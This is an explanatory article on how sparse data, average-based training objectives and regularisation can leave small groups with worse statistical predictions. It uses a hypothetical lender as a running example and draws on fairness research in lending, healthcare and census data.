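# Algorithmic bias against small groups from sparse data and average-based learning objectives

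## Predictions, average loss and small groups

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unjustified disadvantage that a computer system's outputs create for some group. One form affects groups that make up a small part of a population. Lenders, parole boards, employers and hospitals use statistical models that learn from past cases to predict outcomes in new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The people who build such a model usually judge it by its average error over everyone, or by the money it brings in. A small group adds little to either figure, so a model can make crude or wrong predictions about the group's members and still score very well.

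It is less clear how often this happens and how much of it is due to the model rather than the records it learns from. Answering these questions requires a few precise terms.

### The basic terms

A *predictor* is a rule that gives each person an estimated probability of an outcome. A lender's predictor might give one applicant a 0.85 chance of repaying and another 0.40. The definition and most of the notation used here come from a theoretical computer science paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). In its notation, x is the prediction about a person and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not.

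The *true probability*, written p*, is the chance that o equals 1 given all the information available about the person. If nine in ten of the applicants who look alike in every available respect would repay, each of them has a true probability of 0.9. Nobody observes p* directly. A lender sees only whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, and a single repayment is compatible with both 0.9 and 0.3. Knowing p* also doesn't mean knowing the outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare the lender's position to forecasting rain for a particular day a year ahead, because a good deal of uncertainty remains however thorough the bank is. The true probabilities also depend on what information is available. Adding a new column to the data can spread them apart, because people who looked alike no longer do.

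*Squared loss*, (o − x)², measures how far a prediction was from what happened. A score of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if the applicant defaults. The *average loss* is the mean of these losses over everyone in the population or the training data. If ten applicants all score 0.8 and eight of them repay, the average loss is 0.16. If 0.8 was the true probability for each of the ten, no other set of scores could be expected to do better. In general, the predictor with the smallest expected squared loss is the true probability, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. A lender cannot compute this probability from a limited number of past cases, because the number of possible combinations of features grows exponentially with the number of features. A learning algorithm therefore searches a restricted family of rules for one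 with a small average loss on the available cases.

A decision-maker turns scores into decisions with a *cut-off*, saying yes to anyone who scores at or above it. With a cut-off of 0.7, a lender approves an applicant who scores 0.75 and refuses one who scores 0.65. The right cut-off depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Barocas and colleagues derive a cut-off of one half when both are equally bad; if a bad loan costs the lender more than a missed good one, the cut-off has to rise. An error in a score changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the person across the cut-off. An applicant with a true probability of 0.95 who gets a score of 0.75 still gets the loan, while one with a true probability of 0.75 who gets a score of 0.65 is refused, although the error is half as large.

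A *protected group* is one that law or ethics shields from discrimination, such as women applying for a mortgage. According to Barocas's *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 first listed race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and later laws added age, pregnancy, disability, genetic information and sexual orientation. The *group share* is the fraction of the population that belongs to a group, so 30 wheelchair users among 1,000 applicants have a share of 0.03. A protected group can be large, as with women, who are about half the population, and a small group can have no legal protection, as with people who moved house last month. Only the group's share affects an average, but its protected status bears on how seriously to take the result.

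The last concept is *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if, among people given a score of v, a fraction v have the outcome. When 100 applicants receive a score of 0.8 and 80 of them repay, the predictor is calibrated at that score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an approximate version, in which the average true probability of the people who share a score must lie within a small margin α of that score, for all but a fraction α of the group. A predictor can be calibrated over the whole population but not within a single group. If ten of those 100 applicants come from a small community and only five of the ten repay, the score of 0.8 matches the repayment rate of the full 100 but is well above the small community's rate of 0.5.

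### The claim and where it came from

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state the claim under study using mortgages as an example. Suppose that members of a protected community S are, on average, financially disadvantaged and unlikely to repay. An algorithm designed to optimise the lender's returns "might devote resources to learning outside of S", where there is more to gain, and assign one fixed, low probability to everyone inside it. The members of S who would have repaid then get no loans. If S already has few borrowers, these refusals can keep the number low, because a lender learns about repayment only from people it has lent to.

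The passage is a thought experiment, not a report of something a bank did, and it serves to motivate a new standard of fairness called multicalibration (roughly, calibration within a great many groups at once). It rests on three conditions, any of which could fail. First, learning has to use limited resources, such as money, computing time or the model's flexibility, since otherwise an optimiser would gain nothing by neglecting S. Second, those resources have to bring less improvement inside S than outside it. Third, the lender must have, or be able to get, data that distinguish the good risks in S from the bad ones, since otherwise the best anyone could do is give everybody in S the same score.

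The best-known forerunner of the passage is Moritz Hardt's essay *How big data is unfair* (2014), which argued to a general audience that decisions made by mathematics are not necessarily neutral. Hardt, a computer scientist, argued that unfairness would remain even with a "mythical source of unbiased training data". He reasoned that classifiers generally improve with more examples and that there are always proportionately fewer examples of a minority, so models of minorities will tend to be worse.

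Hardt limited this argument to cases where what the classifier learns from the general population does not transfer faithfully to the minority, a condition that later retellings sometimes drop. Where the two groups are alike in the relevant ways, more examples from one may help both. As an example of groups that differ, he described a social network that tries to sort real user names from fake ones. Among white American men, a real name tends to be short and common, so a unique name suggests a fake. In some other groups, names are far more varied and a unique one is ordinary, so the same feature can suggest that the name is real. An overall error rate of 5% in such a system could reflect unavoidable uncertainty spread over everyone. If one user in ten has an ethnic name, it could equally come from a classifier that is wrong about half of all ethnic names and right about all the rest.

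Hardt mainly emphasized the number of examples, though he also noted that a standard algorithm trained on everyone would in effect learn the majority's rule. Hanna Wallach went further in a talk that appears in The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. She concluded that the usual goal of good performance on average may itself harm a minority, so part of the fault would lie in the objective rather than the data.

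Legal research was reaching similar conclusions. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, examined data mining under American employment discrimination law. They argued that the discrimination it produces is almost always unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and hard to explain to a court. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, described the steps at which discrimination can enter data mining. One example closely resembles the mortgage passage. Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may indicate little about skill and is an especially poor guide for groups whose members less often attend famous universities. More detailed information would identify the capable candidates, but it costs money, while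 the university's name is free. Even an unprejudiced employer may therefore decide that better assessments of these applicants are not worth paying for.

### Three causes of unequal predictions

A group can get worse predictions than other groups because there is too little data about it, because the training objective gives it little weight, or because the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. Each of these causes can produce the same unequal scores, and people often confuse them.

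Data on a group can be sparse because it covers too few people or records too few facts about each. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider both possibilities for their community S. Only a handful of its members may ever have received loans, or the recorded attributes may not be enough to identify the qualified members. In the extreme case, the only recorded attribute is membership of S. Sparse data need not result from a decision about the group. Barocas retells Kate Crawford's example of Street Bump, a Boston smartphone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a moving car and reported them automatically. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones, so the app would underreport their potholes.

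An objective can neglect a group even when data about it is plentiful. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, give the example of predicting college performance from the SAT, the American admissions test. In their example, members of the majority hire tutors, sit the exam several times and report only their best score. Members of the minority do none of these things, so the same score means something different for them. If a single rule that ignores group membership cannot fit both populations, minimising overall error will make it fit the majority, because the majority is larger. Adding ten times as many students in the same proportions would make the estimates steadier, but the rule would still fit the majority. Checking whether such an increase helps the minority is therefore a rough way to tell this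 problem from a shortage of data. The distinction is imperfect. Chouldechova and Roth add that gathering more data can partly relieve the problem, and extra examples from the minority alone both add information and raise the group's weight in the training average.

Biased labels cause a different kind of failure. A model meant to predict crime usually learns from arrests, since nobody has a record of who committed crimes, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. Barocas and colleagues point out that bias in the outcome variable is sure to carry over into the predictions, while bias in other variables may not. They contrast arrest with failure to appear in court, which a court can record accurately. Neither more data nor a heavier weight for the group corrects a biased label, because a model that fit the arrest records perfectly for everyone would still reproduce the pattern of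 policing.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping these causes apart. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, including records on credit risk and reoffending. In some runs they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group's examples, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Deleting examples caused less discrimination than the literature had suggested. Biased labels were far more harmful, especially when other features revealed group membership.

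That result is a warning against assuming that small numbers must do great harm. It is broadly consistent with Hardt's condition, since missing examples matter little where the majority's patterns also hold for the smaller group. The experiment cannot show whether scarcity or the objective is the more serious problem, because the models all minimised ordinary accuracy-based losses, and each deletion therefore both removed information about the group and reduced its weight in the average.

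Practical guidance has begun to make this distinction too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places "representation bias" in data collection and "learning bias" in the model. It recommends addressing representation bias by collecting data group by group and reporting results separately for each group. For learning bias, it recommends changing the objective, by weighting groups in the loss or by minimising the worst result for any group. From here on, "neglect" of a small group covers both scarce data and an objective that gives the group little weight. Biased labels are a large subject of their own and are relevant here only where someone might mistake them for neglect.

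### A running example

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 belong to group S, a share of 0.05. The application form doesn't ask about membership in S, but other features on it, such as address and occupation, reveal it. Only a record of on-time rent payments shows which members of S are good risks.

| Applicants | Number | On-time rent record | True probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
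| Group S | 200 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Group S | 300 | No | 0.3 |
| Majority | 9,500 | Predicts nothing | Depends on ordinary features |

The lender does not have rent records but could buy them, so the true probabilities in the table take them into account. Buying them for the majority would waste money, because the ordinary features already capture everything the records could add.

The lender earns 3 units on a repaid loan and loses 7 on a default. A loan to someone who repays with probability p therefore earns 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7 on average, so the break-even cut-off is p = 0.7. The 200 members of S with a rent record have repayment probabilities well above the cut-off, and the 300 without one have probabilities well below it. The lender records every repayment and default correctly, so biased labels do not affect how the 200 are treated.

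## How sparse data raises error for small groups

Suppose the lender in the running example starts with records of 500 past borrowers, drawn at random from a population just like its applicants. About 25 of them belong to group S, whose members repay with an average probability of 0.54. A rate p estimated from n cases has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near one half, the standard error is 0.10 for the 25 borrowers in S and 0.023 for the other 475. The lender could easily estimate the repayment rate in S as 0.44 or 0.64, while its estimate for the majority will seldom be wrong by more than 0.05.

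Twenty-five cases can still be enough for a simple question. If the lender had the rent records, about ten of the 25 would show on-time payment, and each of those ten repays with probability 0.9. The chance that fewer than seven of them repay, which would put the estimated rate below the cut-off of 0.7, is only about 1%. Learning from several features at once is harder. Four yes-or-no features split people into 16 combinations, which leaves on average fewer than two cases per combination in S and about 30 in the majority.

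### Too few people, too small a share, too few facts

The lender's sample is small but proportional, since S makes up 5% of both the records and the population. In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) call distortion from limited sample size alone *sample size bias*. They define it as the gap between two groups' results when a model learns from m records, minus the gap that would remain with unlimited records. They use *underrepresentation bias* for the change in the gap when the groups' shares of the sample differ from their shares of the population.

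A larger sample reduces the standard error for a small group, but it doesn't change the group's weight in the training average if the group's share of the data stays the same. If only five of the 500 borrowers came from S, the standard error for S would be 0.22, and S would carry 1% of the weight in the training average instead of 5%. At that rate, the lender would need 2,500 records to include 25 members of S, and S would still carry 1% of the weight.

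The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, is a well-known case of underrepresentation. Its original participants were nearly all white, and the heart-disease risk formula derived from it gave inaccurate predictions for other populations (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*). When researchers re-estimated the formula on racially diverse groups, using the same risk factors, it performed about equally well across races, so the risk factors were adequate and the problem was the lack of nonwhite participants.

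Other datasets include the people but lack some of the facts about them. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study government records that are more complete for people who rely on public services. A US agency can often see the medical claims of someone on public insurance but not those of someone with private insurance. The privately insured patient's record then shows zero visits, just as it would for someone who never saw a doctor. This differs from ordinary missing data, where a blank or a code marks the gap and an analyst can try to fill it in. Thin credit files are the nearest equivalent in lending.

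Suppose half of the 200 reliable payers in S have landlords who report nothing, so their rent records read "no". The "no" category in S now holds 400 people, 100 with a true repayment probability of 0.9 and 300 with 0.3, and its overall repayment rate is 0.45. The lender refuses all of them, including the 100 good risks. Data on more borrowers with the same kind of file would make the 0.45 estimate more precise but would not help the lender identify the good risks.

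In the example, the difference between "yes" and "no" has also shrunk, from 0.6 to 0.45. Akpinar and colleagues prove that under-reporting shrinks a feature's estimated effect towards zero in a simple linear model, and by more as the under-reporting grows. Correcting the model is not enough, because it still has to score new people from faulty records. In their experiments, even the true coefficients could lead to worse disparities than coefficients fitted to the faulty data. They found that under-reporting usually widened disparities on real data, although in theory it can narrow them. Fuller records can also put people at a disadvantage. Critics of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, objected that it drew on data about families who used public services, so low-income families came under more scrutiny because their records were fuller.

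### Bias, variance and noise

A group's error can therefore come from several sources, and more data addresses only some of them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these sources with a standard piece of statistics. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For squared loss, a group's expected error is then

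group error = noise + bias + variance.

*Noise* is the error that would remain even if every score were the true probability given the recorded features. *Bias* is the squared distance between the model's average prediction over all those samples and the true probability, and here it has nothing to do with prejudice. *Variance* measures how much the predictions vary from one sample to the next. Bias and variance together make up the *excess risk*, the error above that of the best possible predictor. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the sum needs a correction, because variation between samples will sometimes make the model right where its usual prediction is wrong.

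The gap between two groups splits up in the same way, into a difference in noise, a difference in bias and a difference in variance. Each calls for a different response:

| Source of the gap | Typical cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Few records from one group | More records, especially from that group |
| Bias | A model too rigid to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | Features that predict less well for one group | Additional features |

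In the lender example, the noise is much larger than the variance. Without rent records, the lender can do no better for S than assign everyone a rate of 0.54, which leaves noise of 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248. Estimating that rate from 25 cases adds a variance of about 0.010, and even unlimited further cases would remove only that 0.010. Buying the rent records would cut the noise to 0.162, because the lender could then distinguish people with a rate of 0.9 from those with a rate of 0.3. But if the lender then fitted a rule that gave the rent record the same effect for everyone, the majority, for whom the record predicts nothing, would pull that effect towards zero. The resulting error would be bias, like the misfit in the SAT example.

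Chen and colleagues also prove that when two groups differ in noise, a model can bring the expected gap to zero only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. Adding bias or variance can mean making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. They consider this hard to justify in medicine, which is their main reason for preferring data collection to constraints on the model.

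More data could close some of the gaps in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but not all of them. In the clearest success, a model predicted reviewers' ratings from 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for reviews of women's books and 0.224 for reviews of men's. The estimated noise was almost the same for both groups, which suggested that the gap came from a shortage of examples. Adding reviews of both groups' books lowered both errors but left the gap in place. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

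The second dataset held US census records on 32,561 people, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in miss rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues extrapolated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in miss rates and 0.08 in false-alarm rates. Men made up two-thirds of the sample but were harder to predict overall and had higher estimated noise. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded features explained managers' pay better for men. If so, finer job categories would help.

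Chen and colleagues predicted in-hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. White patients were 71% of the total, but Hispanic patients, at about 3%, had the lowest error, so group size alone does not reliably indicate which groups get bad predictions. More training data lowered the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more records would not help. For these patients, the researchers recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller histories instead.

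These diagnoses are less certain than the formula implies. An analyst can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise is very hard to measure when there are many features, and extrapolating a learning curve to infinite data is a rough substitute. Training a separate model for each group raised the error for both groups in preliminary tests, since neither model could learn from the other group's records.

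### Dividing a data budget

If records are what a group lacks, the next question is how many to collect from whom. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error of group g as

σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is what only the group's own records can teach, the second is what anyone's records can teach, and δ is a floor that no amount of data lowers. The sizes σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups. The exponents p and q determine how quickly error falls. If group membership makes no difference to prediction, and the model reflects this, σ is zero and the mix of records does not matter. This is the case that Hardt excluded from his argument.

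Now suppose that σ² is the same for two groups and that p = 1, so that the first term halves whenever a group's records double. This is how the squared error of an estimated rate behaves. Write γ for the share of the small group, n_S for its number of records and n_M for the majority's. The part of the average loss that depends on the mix is

σ² × [γ/n_S + (1 − γ)/n_M].

With a fixed total number of records, the split is best when moving a record between groups no longer helps, which means γ/n_S² = (1 − γ)/n_M². Then n_S/n_M = √(γ/(1 − γ)), so each group should receive records in proportion to the square root of its share. For a 5% group, the ratio is 0.229, which gives it about 19% of the sample. The table compares this split with two simpler rules for a total of 500 records, with σ² set to 0.25, the value for a rate near one half.

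| Rule | Records from S | Records from majority | Excess risk in S | Excess risk in majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 25 | 475 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Square root | 93 | 407 | 0.0027 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Equal sampling gives exactly the same average error as proportional sampling, although it reduces the error in group S to a tenth. The square-root rule gives an average error 28% lower than either method.

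Someone who cares only about average loss, and can choose whom to sample, should collect more from a small group than its share, which counts against a simple version of the neglect argument. Rolf and colleagues draw the same conclusion for any number of groups that differ only in size. The first records from a group reduce its error the most, and this more than makes up for the group's low weight in the average. Under proportional sampling, the lender has 19 times as many records from the majority as from S, so one more record from S reduces the error in S 361 times as much as one more majority record reduces the majority's error. The majority counts for 19 times as much in the average, so the record from S still reduces average error 19 times as much.

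However, the conclusion depends heavily on p = 1. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five real datasets, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, so a group's error fell much more slowly as its own records increased. At p = 0.5, the best share for a 5% group is about 12%, which lowers average error by only about 3% compared with proportional sampling. At p = 0.1, the best share is 6.4%. Equal sampling gives the same average error as proportional sampling at p = 1, but a higher one at these lower values. The fitted exponents also often differed between groups, whereas the formula for the best division assumes they are the same.

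Collection costs can reverse this result. If a record from S costs r times as much as one from the majority, the best share for S falls below 5% once r exceeds 19^p. With p = 1, records from S would have to cost 19 times as much, which must be rare. The threshold drops to about 4.4 with p = 0.5 and about 1.3 with p = 0.1. At the slow learning rates common in real data, a modest extra cost is therefore enough to push the best share below 5%. The best share also falls if the group's own records bring less improvement, meaning a lower σ².

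*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four hypothetical countries, where a researcher buys labelled satellite images to train a deforestation detector. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 from the third country and 1 from any other. Each image is 30% as useful for the other countries as for its own. Buying 200 images from each country gives an average performance of 18.8. Spending the whole budget on the first and fourth countries gives the highest possible average, 21.4, but performance in the third country drops from 19.5 to 17.3. The second country, whose own images are only half as informative, gains slightly, from 16.7 to 17.3, because the researcher can afford more images in total.

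Whether the third country has been wronged depends on what the researcher values, and Cai and colleagues have the researcher state this by setting a weight for each group. Their procedure buys data in batches. It uses recent batches to estimate how much another unit of spending would improve each group's results, then buys data for the group with the largest weighted gain. They prove that this finds the best division of the budget when returns diminish and one group's data does not change the value of another's.

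They also use it to criticise the popular rule of always sampling from the group with the worst results. In a simulation of genetic risk scores, people of European ancestry had worse results at every stage, so the rule spent the whole remaining budget on them for very little gain. The same money would have helped people of African ancestry much more. The simulation's settings determined which group had worse results, so that difference is not a finding about genetics. In actual genetic studies, by their account, 78% of participants are of European ancestry and 2% are of African ancestry. The simulation shows that a group's current error is a poor guide to how much new data would help that group.

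### Better data or heavier weights

A developer who cannot collect more data from a small group can give the group's existing records extra weight. Rolf and colleagues compared collecting more data with reweighting by holding the size of the training set fixed and varying each group's share from zero to 100 percent. Their five datasets covered everyday images, photographs of skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes.

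The composition of the data had the more consistent effect. Weighting records to match the population helped little on the course and income data, and it increased the loss on the book reviews. Training to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, tested on the two image tasks, worked better. Both methods helped most when one group had almost no records, and the benefit shrank as the mix approached its best value. This is largely because weighting adds no new records. If five borrowers from S each count five times, they carry the weight of 25, but the estimate still rests on five people and its standard error is still 0.22.

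Over a wide middle range of mixes, the average loss also hardly changed, while the losses of the separate groups often moved a good deal. A developer who watches only the average would therefore have no strong reason to choose a mix that is good for the small group, even though such a mix would often barely raise the average loss. Finding such a mix is difficult, however. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre to choose the mix for a larger collection. On average, this gave the lowest worst-group loss of the three strategies they compared, without raising the average loss. But for a new sample of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten repetitions.

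### When more data does not help

Companies have fixed some of these failures by collecting more data. Rolf and colleagues note that after an audit exposed the errors of commercial facial recognition on certain groups, companies gathered more data on those groups and often improved overall accuracy as well. But this approach assumes that the new records resemble those of the people the model will be used on, that the model can make use of them, and that their labels are sound. Recent studies have found cases where each assumption fails.

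Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested the first assumption with data from 12 US hospitals. A hospital that has used all its own records can usually get more training data only from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care and measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher risk score than one who survives. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. At another, the AUC was 0.842 with local data alone, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. They rated two hospitals as more similar the harder it was for a simple classifier to tell their records apart. Differences in patients' age, sex and race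 did not significantly predict which data would help.

The effect on the worst-off patients was even less predictable. With data from the three most similar hospitals added, accuracy for the worst-off subgroup rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at the hospital whose AUC had improved to 0.855. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall, which is plausible because they tested on only 400 patients per hospital. The shortage of cases that makes it hard to train a model for a small group also makes it hard to check whether new data has helped that group.

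Rolf and colleagues found a similar case in the skin-lesion images. One contributing study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all showing harmless lesions. Leaving out that study's images shrank the training set by more than 40% but raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

Matching the population's make-up does not guarantee equal results either. Borza and colleagues varied the mix of groups in data on law students, borrowers, patients and workers, and found that more representative datasets rarely produced fairer classifiers. In intensive-care data, they found a mix that equalised the AUC between age groups, but no mix did so for ethnicity or gender. In census income data, changing the mix had little effect until one group was almost absent. They attribute these results to some groups being harder to learn about. In a simple model with one feature, equal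 expected error requires the number of records from each group to be proportional to the square of its noise level, so a group with three times the noise needs nine times as many records. Collecting that many may exceed the budget, and the resulting sample would be very different from the population.

A more flexible model sometimes narrowed a gap that changing the mix of groups in the training data could not. On the income data, Borza and colleagues let their decision trees grow deeper and trained them for more steps. The gap between men and women narrowed whatever the mix, which suggests that part of it was what Chen and colleagues call bias. Overall accuracy generally improved too, falling only at the highest settings. The sampling method also mattered. In another test, Borza and colleagues raised a group's share by choosing which hospitals to sample rather than by picking patients directly.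 When this pushed an ethnic or gender group above its share of the population, predictions got worse for every group, presumably because the choice of hospitals also changed much else in the data.

Adding data on a small group can widen the measured gap between groups when the labels already link group to outcome. Zhioua and colleagues trained models on Dutch census data with 100 men and a growing number of women, from 2 up to 100, picked at random. On every measure but AUC, the gap between the sexes grew as the sample became more balanced. Their explanation is that a model trained on few women makes little use of sex as a feature, but with more women it learns the link between sex and outcome in the records. They also altered the datasets so that 90% of one group and 10% of the other had favourable outcomes, and found that a small training sample could understate the gap by as much as 0.38.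 A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the sample is small.

The gap shrank when Zhioua and colleagues added only women with favourable outcomes. They recommend balancing outcomes this way for decisions such as lending, where they hold that sex should not affect the result. But this method trains the model on a higher success rate for women than the records show. That may be a reasonable correction if past decisions wrongly denied women those outcomes. If the labels are accurate, as they are for the lender in the running example, the scores for S would be too high. The lender would approve members of S who are likely to default, and still could not tell which members are good risks.

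## Why optimising the average can direct effort away from small groups

If the lender in the running example had millions of past cases and no mistakes in the repayment records, its estimates for group S would be almost as steady as its estimates for the majority. It could still end up with a poor model for S, because a small group contributes little to the average error that training minimises.

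For any predictor f, the average loss is

L(f) = 0.05 × L_S(f) + 0.95 × L_M(f),

where L_S is the average loss within S and L_M is the average loss within the majority. With more groups there are more terms, each multiplied by the group's share. An improvement of 0.01 in S lowers the average by 0.0005, while the same improvement in the majority lowers it by 0.0095, or 19 times as much.

These weights matter only when lowering one group's loss means accepting a higher loss for another, for example because the groups share a budget or must be scored by the same rule. If the lender can change the scores in S without affecting anyone else's, it minimises the average by minimising each group's loss separately, and multiplying a loss by 0.05 does not change which scores minimise it.

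### What a developer spends on a model

The "resources" in the mortgage example of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could be several things. One is *capacity*, the number of separate patterns a rule can represent. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, has more capacity if it can include more questions. Another is money for features the lender has to buy. The resources could also be computing time for tuning, which means training a model under many different settings and keeping the version with the lowest average loss, or analysts' limited time to investigate oddities in the data.

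A developer who cares only about the average puts the next unit of any of these where the fall in a group's error, multiplied by the group's share, is largest. For training records, this can favour a small group, because the first few records from a group reduce its error so much. But a new feature or an extra question in a tree can't be added in part, so the developer can't make a small first addition for S that brings a similarly large gain.

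The rent records show how the sums work out. Without them, the lender scores everyone in S 0.54. Ignoring the split between the 40% with a good record and the 60% without one adds

0.4 × (0.9 − 0.54)² + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.54)² = 0.0864

to the squared error in S but only 0.05 × 0.0864, or 0.0043, to the average. Now suppose that the analysts have time for one project, and that the alternative to the rent records is a refinement that would cut the majority's error by 0.005. That would lower the average by 0.95 × 0.005, or 0.00475. The refinement wins, even though it improves the majority's predictions by about a seventeenth as much as the rent records would improve the predictions for S.

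The result is similar if the lender measures profit instead of squared error. Everyone in S scores 0.54, below the cut-off of 0.7, so the lender refuses them all and earns nothing from them. With the rent records it would lend to the 200 good risks and earn 10 × 0.9 − 7 = 2 units on each, or 400 in all. It will therefore pay at most 400 units for the records, however much the loans are worth to the 200 borrowers.

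Whether the size of S matters here depends on the type of cost. If a data company charges for each applicant, the lender will pay up to 400/500 = 0.8 units per member of S, whether S has 50 members or 5,000. But a contract, new software and a month of an analyst's time cost about as much for a small group as for a large one. If these come to 1,000 units, the purchase is worthwhile only when S has more than 1,250 members. A group's small size is a disadvantage in itself only where there are fixed costs like these, or where something else has to be shared.

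### One rule for two patterns

Two groups often have to share one decision rule. Chouldechova and Roth's SAT example can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that tutoring and repeated attempts add 100 points to majority students' scores, so majority students do well at college if they score at least 1200, and minority students do well if they score at least 1100. Suppose also that the college must use one cut-off for everybody, that minority students are 5% of applicants, and that each group's scores are evenly spread within the range from 1100 to 1200.

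With a cut-off of 1200, the college makes no mistakes about majority students but turns away every capable minority student who scored between 1100 and 1200. If it lowers the cut-off to 1190, it admits some of those students, but for each of them it also admits 19 majority students who will struggle. The cut-off with the fewest mistakes is therefore 1200, and it stays there, with no compromise between the two groups, as long as the minority makes up less than half of applicants.

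Squared loss does produce a compromise, though not a generous one. Suppose the lender has bought the rent records for everyone, and that 40% of the majority have a record of on-time payment, as in S. The lender fits a linear rule in which other features set the right average score for each group, but the rent record has a single effect, b, on everybody's score. In S the true effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and in the majority it is zero. The value of b with the smallest average loss is the average of the two, weighted by group share:

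b = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.03.

Members of S with a good rent record then score 0.558 and those without one score 0.528. Both scores are below the cut-off of 0.7, so the lender still refuses them all, even though it has paid for the information that separates them. For members with a good record to reach the cut-off, b would have to be about 0.27, which would require S to make up 44% of the applicants.

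A shared rule can even be worse for a small group than ignoring the feature. If a feature raised the true probability by 0.3 in the majority and lowered it by 0.3 in S, the same weighting would give an effect of +0.27 for everyone. The squared error in S would then be 3.6 times what it would be if the lender left the feature out. Hardt's example of unusual names has this structure.

In both cases, a second coefficient fixes the problem by letting the feature have its own effect in S. It adds very little capacity, so it is fair to ask why a developer would leave it out.

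### Regularisation and rare patterns

Developers often limit a model's capacity because a very flexible model will *overfit*, or learn chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new cases. Methods for preventing this are called *regularisation*, and they usually add a penalty for complexity to the loss. For example, a decision tree might add a question only if doing so lowers the average training loss by at least 0.005.

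With that penalty, the tree will not split S by rent records, because doing so lowers the average by only 0.0043. An equally informative split of the majority would lower it by 0.082, far more than the penalty. Although the penalty isn't defined by group, it sets a minimum group size. A group with the same internal divisions as S needs a share of at least 5.8% for the tree to split it.

The developer cannot remove the penalty on added features without letting in chance patterns. With 500 training records, a feature unrelated to repayment will typically lower the training loss by about 0.0005 by chance, and the best of 100 such features will lower it by about 0.003. A penalty high enough to exclude these patterns is almost high enough to exclude the real pattern in S. With 50,000 records, the chance reductions are a hundred times smaller, so the developer can lower the penalty accordingly.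 More data from everybody therefore helps S in this case, although S's share of the data stays the same.

*Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) looked for this effect in census records, using a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. About 11% of the women earned that much, but a version with only five trees predicted that 6% did. A version with 50 trees came closer to the true figure. Overall accuracy was 85% with five trees and 86% with 50, so a developer who judged the models by overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the larger one.

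In data about reoffending, a decision tree with 30 end points predicted new cases more accurately than one with 1,349. But the smaller tree also underestimated reoffending more, particularly among white defendants, who reoffended less often than average. The error worked in these defendants' favour, because it made them look safer than they were. Simplifying a model moves its predictions towards the common outcome, which hurts a group only when its members want the rarer outcome.

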